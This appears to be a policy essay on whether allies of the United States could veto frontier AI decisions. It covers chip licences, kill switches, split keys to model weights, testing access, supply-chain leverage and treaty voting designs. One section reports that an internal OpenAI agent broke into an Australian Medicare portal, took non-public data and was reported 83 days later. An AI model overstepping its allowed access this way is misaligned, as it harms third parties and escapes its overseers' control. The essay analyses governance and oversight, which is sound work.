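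A licence can also expire after a set time, so refusing to renew it works as a remote off-switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could require signatures from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If every government has to sign, each has a veto.

If the licences last 30 days and Britain objects to a training run on the tenth day, the chips keep working for 20 more days and then stop. A one-day licence would make the veto much faster, but a failure at the licensing office or a broken connection would have 30 times as many chances to stop the chips by accident.

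Forethought proposes a blunter device, kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of all founding countries could use. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the switches are partly a safeguard in case the American government seizes the data centres after the project succeeds. If a switch needs a signal from abroad, the Americans could disable it by cutting the cable. That wouldn't work with licensed chips, which stop when no new licence arrives.

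A general off-switch also stops harmless work on the same chips, which would make an ally reluctant to use it. The flexible design could always allow a basic set of safe activities and require approval only for particular ones, such as a very large training run. The chip would then have to distinguish between kinds of work. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant hardware to do this eventually, but would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

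In 2025 these locks existed mostly as designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for AI development, but manufacturers would have to build it into future chips, and they would probably do so only if a law or treaty required it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker could not defeat the lock by disabling just one. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes years, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer still.

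An ally would also need to trust the lock. According to *Embedded Off-Switches*, outsiders would have to investigate the chip's design, its manufacture and how the keys were installed. Most leading designers of these chips are American, so British engineers would be checking an American product for a hidden way around a British veto. The coded locks on warheads in Europe served the opposite purpose of protecting the possessor against its allies.

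Old chips without a lock would be a serious gap for many years. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, running one copy of the finished system needs eight, and the possessor has only 5,000 chips without a lock. Training on those would take 1,800 days, or about five years, so the licence effectively blocks it. But the same chips could run 625 copies of a system that already exists. A licence could therefore be a fairly good veto over training while barely limiting a small group that wanted to use a finished system in secret.

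### Hidden copies, successors and lost shares

A split key fails completely if the possessor kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from before they were locked. Training produces readable weights on the developer's own machines, so such a copy exists until someone deletes it. Deletion is almost impossible to prove, because a portable drive can hold a copy of even a very large model. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

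*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few data centres during and after training, with security, including against insiders, that another country can check. It warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. The allies' problem is harder in one respect, because the insider they most need to guard against owns the data centre. They would probably need their own inspectors there before training started. A chip licence works better against a hidden copy of the weights, because the copy is useless without computing power. It fails only to the extent that whoever holds the copy has chips without locks.

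The possessor could also train a successor, which a key to the first model would not control. The developer still has the data, the software and the people that produced the first. A split model has a similar weakness. Experiments by Martic and colleagues suggest that a possessor with most of the weights may be able to retrain the rest with less compute than starting again would take. The allies would have to put a new lock on every new model, and the possessor could refuse a lock on the next model without breaking any promise about the first.

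Chip licences would also cover successors, as long as training them took a lot of computing power. Better algorithms reduce that requirement. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A run that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Forethought's treaty requires approval, would then need only 10²², where Scher and his colleagues would begin monitoring. Forethought would let the treaty organisation adjust its threshold, but the organisation would first have to learn of the improvement, and the developer would have good reason to keep it secret. Scher and his colleagues would restrict research on the algorithms themselves. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and intelligence work, though this would be far more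 intrusive than a lock.

The third hard case is an accident. In a three-of-three split, a fire that destroys one government's share locks the weights for good. A two-of-three split survives the fire, but it gives no one a veto, because the other two holders can open the lock whether the third share has burned or its owner refuses to use it. Any lock that tolerates the loss of a share has the same problem.

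Careful storage solves part of this problem. Britain could split its own share into three pieces, any two of which would rebuild it, and keep them in vaults in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff. The share would then survive a fire at one vault, and the other governments still could not open the weights without Britain. Each extra vault gives a thief another place to attack, but he would need to rob two of them to get the share.

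That doesn't help if Britain is cut off in an emergency. Suppose a cyberattack disables London's licensing office the day before the licences for American chips need renewal, and the United States wants those chips to defend against the same attack. The chips would stop even though Britain never refused. An American government that foresaw this would ask for an emergency override, just as General Lemnitzer worried about troops with weapons they couldn't unlock. If the United States alone held the override, it could bypass the lock whenever it decided there was an emergency. The allies could instead hold the override jointly, or let basic defensive work continue without a licence, but they would have to define that work before the crisis.

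### What allies are told before a release

With either kind of lock, an ally learns that someone wants to use the key, but not what the system can do or what its developer has already done with it. Allies need separate notice of both, which at present comes mainly from companies that volunteer it.

AISI has had the best access of any allied body. A minister told the British Parliament that it had tested over 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and October 2025, some before release and some after (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Developers took part in all of this testing voluntarily.

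That access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times called it the first major model withheld from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, although his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

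Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The precaution is sensible for the United States, but during the delay another government knows about a threat to British systems and British officials do not.

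Britain regained its access in October, after lobbying by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome, a reply also reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The access had stopped and resumed within about a month, and neither change required amending a treaty.

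Other allies have had less access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out. After the American restrictions in June, delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul and asked Washington to inform them earlier if it planned such steps again. The head of South Korea's institute described their unease in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Allies also can't count on seeing American test results. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and has about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

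Even perfect access before release would come too late for some purposes. AISI receives a model after most of its training, and possibly after the company has used it internally for months. A 2026 incident in Australia involved a system at that stage.

### Eighty-three days to notify Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

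OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

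OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia had voiced "extreme concern" about the incident to OpenAI's chief executive. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

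A veto over public release would not have helped Australia, since OpenAI had not released this agent. A veto over internal use would have come almost three months too late, unless Australia had been able to object before OpenAI gave agents of this kind access to the internet. For up to 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, in which case it could not have told an ally sooner. It took another 29 days to send the email.

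Macmillan's officials planned for two leaders to speak by telephone within 40 minutes of a radar warning, while Australia had an inbox that staff checked once a day. A direct line to the right official would have saved most of the nine days lost in Canberra. To shorten the other 83 days, OpenAI would have had to watch its own agents more closely and report what it found at once.

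## What allies could withhold if their refusal were ignored

Suppose OpenAI had asked Australia before it gave agents like this one access to the internet, and Australia had said no. Australia could not have blocked the access itself. It could only have penalised OpenAI or the American government for ignoring the refusal, by withholding something they needed. In 1947 Britain could withhold uranium, and the United States could withhold Marshall aid. Today's allies have chipmaking machines, chips, sites for data centres, engineers and customers, while the United States has most of the strongest AI systems.

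### Machines, materials and chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits on chips. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive expects planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

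If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, AI developers would feel it slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. At about 70 a year since then, there may now be 350 to 400. A year without deliveries would leave chipmakers with roughly 15 per cent fewer machines than they would otherwise have had. (This ignores the fact that newer machines print faster.)

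Withholding service would work much sooner. The Taipei Times report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop without ASML's spare parts, and that ASML can also shut them off remotely. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this if China invaded Taiwan. ASML's *Customer support* puts the company's support staff at around 10,000, and some of their skills are hard to replace. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* gives the example of rewiring the nozzle of the EUV light source, which engineers can learn only from experience. But some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves, so their machines might run a little longer.

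A service cut-off would mostly hit countries other than the United States. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for 63 per cent of ASML's equipment sales that quarter, and the United States for 13 per cent. To deprive American developers of chips, the Netherlands would have to stop factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might have no dispute with the United States.

Taiwan and South Korea could act more directly by refusing to export chips. Taiwan makes the vast majority of the world's advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI processors need. An embargo would stop new supplies within days or weeks, leaving data centres under construction partly empty. This is probably the strongest measure available to allies against the next generation of AI systems. Taiwan also has the most to lose by using it, because it relies on American support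 against China.

Japan has several smaller assets. Tokyo Electron makes machines that etch circuits into silicon, and Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, though not EUV ones. Japanese companies are also leading suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers spread on silicon before printing a circuit. Cutting off photoresist would disrupt production once factories' stocks ran out, probably within months. Refusing to sell new etching machines would take longer to work. Both measures would again affect American developers mainly through factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

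None of these embargoes would stop a model that is already running. A chip in an American data centre needs nothing further from Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands to keep working, and it may last for years. A developer with no new chips could still finish a training run on its existing ones. It could also move chips from serving customers to running more copies of its best system for its own use.

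### Sites, staff and customers

An ally with a data centre on its territory can cut the power and stop whatever is running there within minutes. One such site, the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, was under construction when Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) appeared. But the developer can run the same model weights elsewhere, so it loses only the computing power it had in the ally's country. A shutdown could delay a large training run for longer if the developer had built the site for that run.

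Skilled staff are harder for a government to withhold. Britain can't easily order its citizens to leave jobs at a laboratory in San Francisco, and their departure would slow work on future models but not stop a finished one. The United States, however, can exclude them, as it did with Anthropic's foreign employees in its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ASML's engineers are more useful to an ally because they work for a Dutch company.

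Closing a market takes effect as soon as a developer has to stop selling there, but it only reduces the developer's income, and the model keeps running for everyone else. A threat to close the market could do more if it changed how developers train their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of how European rules affect developers. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork for Europe. On the other, the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market is so expensive that the European rules become the standard for every company that has signed the code.

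Few allies have rules strong enough to make enforcement a serious threat. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction had a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models, and almost no official testing body had the power to act on its findings. Most allies would therefore have to pass new laws before they could threaten enforcement.

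### A simple model of credibility

A possessor will ignore an ally's refusal when it gains more from acting than it expects to lose. Call the gain *G*, the penalty *P*, and the chance that the ally really imposes the penalty *p*. The possessor goes ahead if

*G* > *p* × *P*.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the United States would gain 10 from deploying a system that an ally has refused to accept, but would lose 30 if the ally carried out its threat of an embargo. If Washington thinks the chance of an embargo is 0.2, its expected loss is 6, less than it would gain, so it deploys the system. If it thinks the chance is 0.5, its expected loss is 15, so it holds back. The threat deters Washington only if it thinks the chance of an embargo is above one third.

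That chance depends on how much the embargo would hurt the ally itself. When the ally has to decide, the United States has already deployed the system. An embargo might get the decision reversed, or make the ally's next threat more believable, but the ally will impose it only if those benefits outweigh the harm to itself. Suppose Washington doesn't know how much the ally values them, and considers every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. If the harm to the ally would be 10 on the same scale, there is a 0.5 chance that the ally will impose the embargo, and the refusal works. If Washington then promises to retaliate, raising that harm to 16, the chance drops to 0.2 and the refusal fails, although the embargo would hurt the United States as much as before.

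The ally might do better with a smaller threat. Suppose it threatens only to delay deliveries, in which case the United States would lose 15 and the ally 4, and the chance that it carries out the threat is 0.8. Washington then expects to lose 12 and holds back. But the threat can't be too small, because a penalty below 10 would not deter Washington even if it were certain.

A penalty is more likely with several allies than with one if each can impose the whole penalty alone. If three such allies each have an independent 0.2 chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If all three must act together, it is 0.2³, or less than 0.01. The chip supply chain is closer to the first case, because an advanced chip needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Japanese materials. Market access is closer to the second, because a developer that loses one country can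 sell to the others. The chances would not be independent, though, because Washington could pressure all three governments at once.

An ally can also reward restraint. Karl Mueller, writing with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, divides the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into making them fail, threatening retaliation and rewarding restraint. Allies could back a refusal in the same three ways. A lock makes the forbidden act fail, an embargo punishes it, and an offer of money or a data centre site rewards restraint. If the reward is worth 5 to the United States, defiance gains it only 5 more than restraint, so even the unlikely embargo, with its expected loss of 6, is enough to deter it.

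In this model, penalties are least likely to deter the possessor when it has the most to gain. An American government that believed a system would decide its rivalry with China might put the gain at 100, in which case even a guaranteed penalty of 30 would not stop it. Slow penalties are also weaker than the formula suggests. If an embargo takes two years to hurt, the possessor may expect to find other suppliers before then, perhaps with the help of the system the ally objected to.

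### How much ASML has been worth to the Dutch

The Dutch hold over ASML is the asset that people mention most often. Between 2022 and 2024, the Netherlands had a serious dispute with the United States, which wanted it to stop sales to China of ASML's advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, a generation older than EUV. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at AISI, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about whether control of ASML had given the Dutch any leverage.

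There were some signs that the Netherlands had leverage. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which an American official called a "down payment" towards getting allies to follow. The American and Dutch governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch let ASML ship DUV machines to China for another year, and China's share of ASML's sales doubled from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Dylan found that the delay was less favourable to the Dutch than it looked, because the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance and the Dutch revoked some export licences soon after the Americans learned how many machines ASML was shipping.

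The United States could also have acted without the Dutch. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims the right to control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table". The Americans said they had not used it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because foreign companies might stop using American parts. None of them mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation, so in the model's terms they seem to have put *p* close to zero.

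The Dutch company ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) adds that less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe. If the Dutch cut off American customers and Washington cut off American parts, ASML could soon have few customers and no machines to sell them. Dylan concludes that an ally has leverage only if the possessor can't easily replace its asset, a cut-off would hurt the possessor more than the ally, and the ally could withstand retaliation for long enough. With ASML, the Dutch clearly meet only the first condition.

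This evidence is limited because the two governments were arguing about sales to China. Nobody had proposed withholding machines from the United States, so American officials had little reason to worry about it. A Dutch government that thought an American AI system endangered its people might accept much greater losses than one defending ASML's sales, but it would still need the light source from San Diego.

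Congress has since considered writing this pressure into law. The MATCH Act, introduced in the House in April 2026, would require allies to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. A House committee approved it three weeks later, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). If allies didn't comply within 150 days, Casteels explains, Washington would extend its own controls to any machine with even one American component. The bill would further weaken an ally's control over tools that the ally might want to withhold, though it names no AI system. This applies to Japan too, since the bill's main targets include Nikon and Canon as well as ASML, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

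In early December, Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reported that Congress would decide within weeks whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. By then the allies' deadline was eight months. China had provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of the year, so the Dutch had a lot of money at stake.

The Dutch had already sent a trade delegation to Washington to lobby against the bill when their government told Politico that its reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cites Reuters. The EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies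 "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister kept "all European Union instruments" available but promised not to react impulsively. None of these officials threatened, in these statements, to withhold machines from American customers.

### What the United States could withhold in return

The United States could retaliate much faster than most of its allies. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was disabling both models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that several accounts called this the first export control aimed at specific AI models. If the Dutch had stopped delivering EUV machines that afternoon and Washington had responded with a similar order, European companies would have lost their best AI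 systems before any American developer ran short of chips.

American firms were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms got it back about a week before the government lifted the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. President Trump had also signed an order that month letting developers voluntarily offer their strongest models to the American government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

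An ally can therefore lose early access. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but in September it had to wait for Mythos 5.1. Even the earlier Mythos 5 had gone only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If the British government threatened to ban an American model, its testers might not get early access to the next one. The government would then know less about the systems it wanted to restrain, and British hospitals and banks would have less time to fix the weaknesses those systems could find.

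Dependence on American cloud services and chips creates similar problems. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* warns that allied armed forces are adopting foreign models and infrastructure, often without adequate protection against their withdrawal. The US Cloud Act can also give Washington a way to reach data held outside the United States (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). An ally that replaced American services with its own would probably still need American-designed chips.

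Military protection may matter most. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American security guarantees, and American officials could link these to a dispute about AI without saying so publicly. NATO allies that hesitate even to question nuclear procedures, for fear that Trump will withdraw US forces, would probably be at least as cautious about stopping exports to American AI companies.

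Carrying out its threats also hurts the United States. The June order interrupted service for American customers as well as foreign ones, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" that showed why Europe needed its own AI. Each use of that power gives allies another reason to find other suppliers. That may restrain Washington over the years, but it doesn't help an ally much during a dispute.

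### The argument over middle-power leverage

Writers on AI policy call the advanced economies outside the United States and China "middle powers", and they disagree about how much these countries can achieve. Optimists point to the supply chain. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, says that middle powers "are not powerless" if they hold bottlenecks that the United States and China cannot easily replace. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, their leverage can far exceed their diplomatic weight. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, economists whom Casteels discusses, argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China.

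Casteels objects that Poitiers and Schenk treat the Netherlands as if it were Europe. EU member states control their own exports, so Washington can negotiate with one capital at a time. Poitiers and Schenk are right that Washington has preferred Dutch consent. But the American officials Dylan interviewed thought they could manage without it, and several wished they had pushed harder.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain American developers. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that regulation from abroad worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Now that AI is politically important, a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government to help it avoid complying. He doubts that the EU could then enforce its AI law.

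He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of AI regulation can present it as a foreign idea, which makes safety rules harder to pass in the United States. Middle powers also use up scarce bargaining power on a benefit for the whole world instead of using it to protect their own economies. He would rather they built defences against AI misuse. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

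Leicht's point about enforcement fits the evidence from June and from the dispute over ASML. His claim that foreign regulation turns Americans against safety is plausible, but he supports it mostly with his own impressions of the debate. His argument is also mainly about broad rules for developers. An allied government that refused to allow one act, such as the use of an AI agent on its hospitals' networks, would be defending its own people, and Americans might find that easier to accept.

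He has also proposed that allied democracies build frontier models of their own, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This resembles Britain's decision to build its own bomb when it could not rely on a say over America's. Having their own models would make the allies less dependent on American systems but would not let them stop one.

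Leicht agrees with the optimists about the supply chain more than his title suggests. He accepts that countries with a large part in making chips have "real leverage". He thinks using it would be economically suicidal, but warns that they might do so anyway if the next few years go badly enough for them. This fits the credibility model, because a country that has already lost most of its industry to foreign AI has less to lose from an embargo. Its threats would become more believable as its situation got worse, which is a dangerous way for an ally to gain influence.

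Allies probably have enough leverage for smaller requests, such as a month's notice of a new system, because the possessor loses much less by giving notice than by giving up the system. If refusing to give notice were worth only 2 to Washington, a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 15, which is an expected loss of 3, would be enough to change its decision. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. Britain regained its early access to American models in October 2026 after a minister lobbied for it, but there is no public evidence that he threatened to withhold anything.

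## Proposals for an allied vote on frontier AI, and the arguments over them

Allies who rely on lobbying have to lobby again over every new model. A treaty could give them a standing vote instead, and a few writers have proposed who might hold one and what it would cover.

### Shares and votes in a joint project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is the most specific proposal. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Several governments would jointly own one project to build AGI, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the technical work. Members would agree not to train frontier systems outside it. The design is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

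Forethought proposes nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to making them, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later.

Each country's share of the votes would match its share of the equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Forethought proposes reserving 10 per cent for all countries that respect the limits on training, and selling the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies. Companies would receive profits but no votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that voting power should not follow population, because a country with advanced AI might create millions of digital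 citizens and outvote everyone else.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, which company builds it, how to enforce the agreement, and what limits to place on the written rules the model learns to follow, such as a ban on making it loyal to a single country or person. The list leaves out starting a training run and using a finished model inside the project before deployment, two important acts that the United States could presumably approve by itself.

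If Washington ignored a lost vote, the allies would have to rely on kill switches in the data centres and on their shares of the key to the weights. Forethought suspects that the United States would not accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought that others had broken the agreement. An ally wouldn't need American permission to do this, but it would be destroying its own property, and the Americans could still run a finished model on their remaining chips.

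### Which coalitions could block the United States

Under the plan as Forethought summarizes it, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty printed below the summary requires only two-thirds of the votes. Whether the allies have a veto depends on which rule applies.

The table shows what happens under the draft treaty, assuming that only voting shares count towards the two-thirds and that the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. If the reserved 10 per cent carried no votes, the American share would be higher in every row.

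| Who has bought the 23 points on sale | American share of votes | Votes needed to block a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67.5% | Nobody can block it |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | More than 29.5 of the other 36.5 points |
| Only countries | 52% | More than 33.3 of the other 48 points |

On the day the project opened, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting points, just over two-thirds, and could even amend the treaty alone. The eight allied founders would have 15 points and could never block a decision by themselves. If China bought 20 of the 23 points on sale, all the other members except the United States would have 28 between them, and the allies could not stop an American decision without Chinese votes.

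Under the founders' test, the allies are much stronger. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need the agreement of five allies, and any four could stop it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the allies' shares were equal, four of them would hold 7.5 per cent of the equity. Three allies could not block anything, so no ally would have a veto of its own. All the other members together could not order a deployment over American objections, because their 48 points fall short of a majority.

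The allied veto depends on one clause, which the draft treaty omits. This may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the plan as unfinished work that it doesn't intend to pursue. Its author has also become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks a sudden jump in AI capabilities is less likely than he did when he first wrote the note.

### Belfield's partnership

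Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, doubts that the United States would give its allies votes. He considers decisions by consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by money, and argues that each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. The Multilateral Force failed over much the same problem. Belfield expects the American government would notify or consult the others in a joint project and then decide.

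Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, where allies paid into an American-led project and received technology and contracts according to their contribution. Allies could complain or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Belfield thinks the risk of departures would force Washington to act in ways that most partners could more or less accept.

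Allies can credibly threaten to leave while the project still needs their money, chips and engineers. The threat is much weaker once a system works, because the data centres would be in the United States under American guard, and a departing ally would leave behind everything it had paid for. An ally could bargain harder before joining. Belfield imagines a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he admits that East Asian allies depend on American protection and would much prefer to join the American project.

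Belfield ranks the allied partnership above a private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, and below both for feasibility. The ranking on misuse is surprising, since Washington would make the decisions. Belfield argues that consultation forces officials to produce and discuss evidence, which makes one leader less likely to take a reckless decision in secret. That is plausible, but it is a modest protection against a leader who has already decided. Belfield also writes that the Manhattan Project gave allies no part in decisions. This overlooks the Quebec clause, although the way Britain used the clause in 1945 rather supports him.

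### A veto between rivals

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the strongest vetoes, and it gives them to the United States and China. Those two countries would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and either could overrule the technical body that runs the agreement. The agreement would ban the largest training runs. Medium-sized runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese inspector could stop a run in Texas by declining to sign.

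Britain and Japan could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. The council could invite them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but this would be consultation at most. Scher and colleagues want few voting members so that the agreement can change quickly.

A refusal works here because the ban stays in place unless both sides agree to relax it. Refusing also takes less nerve than it would for an ally, since neither country depends on the other for its defence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a government accused of cheating would have five days to respond. The council could then demand more monitoring, the surrender of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks, whereas no American ally could credibly threaten to bomb an American data centre.

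As drafted, the unanimity rule would also apparently let a member suspected of cheating block short-notice inspections of its own sites, because the council has to approve them. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement protects from interference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

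### Cooperation among democracies without a vote

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. He thinks AI may change geopolitics even more than nuclear weapons did, and warns that governments or companies could use it to seize power, possibly in secret.

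Amodei's coalition would nevertheless give allies no say over American systems, because each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but he doesn't specify who would judge whether the United States had met this condition. He also supports the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American export controls, and this is hard to reconcile with their having full authority over their own affairs.

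Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the essay to 11 June, the day before the US government's order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Allied governments had no vote on the order.

Critics of the essay have mostly objected to the countries it leaves out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an alliance that walls itself off from autocracies as Cold War logic. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that a closed group would lack verification and legitimacy. The group could inspect its own members but not the places where many of the dangers are, and it would expect other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their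 governments had joined.

Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification. He also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set testing standards, and a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He admits that verification is difficult, and notes that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations on inspections for biological weapons.

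Ryan is probably right that a small group of countries would struggle to control a worldwide danger. But the nuclear institutions he recommends as models mainly limit who may acquire nuclear weapons. None gives any other country a vote on whether the United States uses its own, and a global body with that power would face even more American resistance than an allied one. Forethought opposes a global vote partly for this reason. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Forethought concedes that its own list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

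### The case for an allied veto

None of these writers sets out a full argument for giving allies a veto. One can assemble it from their reasons as follows:

1. Checks inside the country that builds frontier AI may fail.
2. Several allied governments are harder to capture together than one government is alone.
3. The allies would learn of a dangerous decision in time.
4. Their refusal would bind the possessor.
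5. The delays that a veto causes would cost less than the misuse it prevents.

If all five are true, allies should have a veto over at least the most dangerous uses of frontier AI. Each is open to a serious objection.

### Whether allies can help when domestic checks fail

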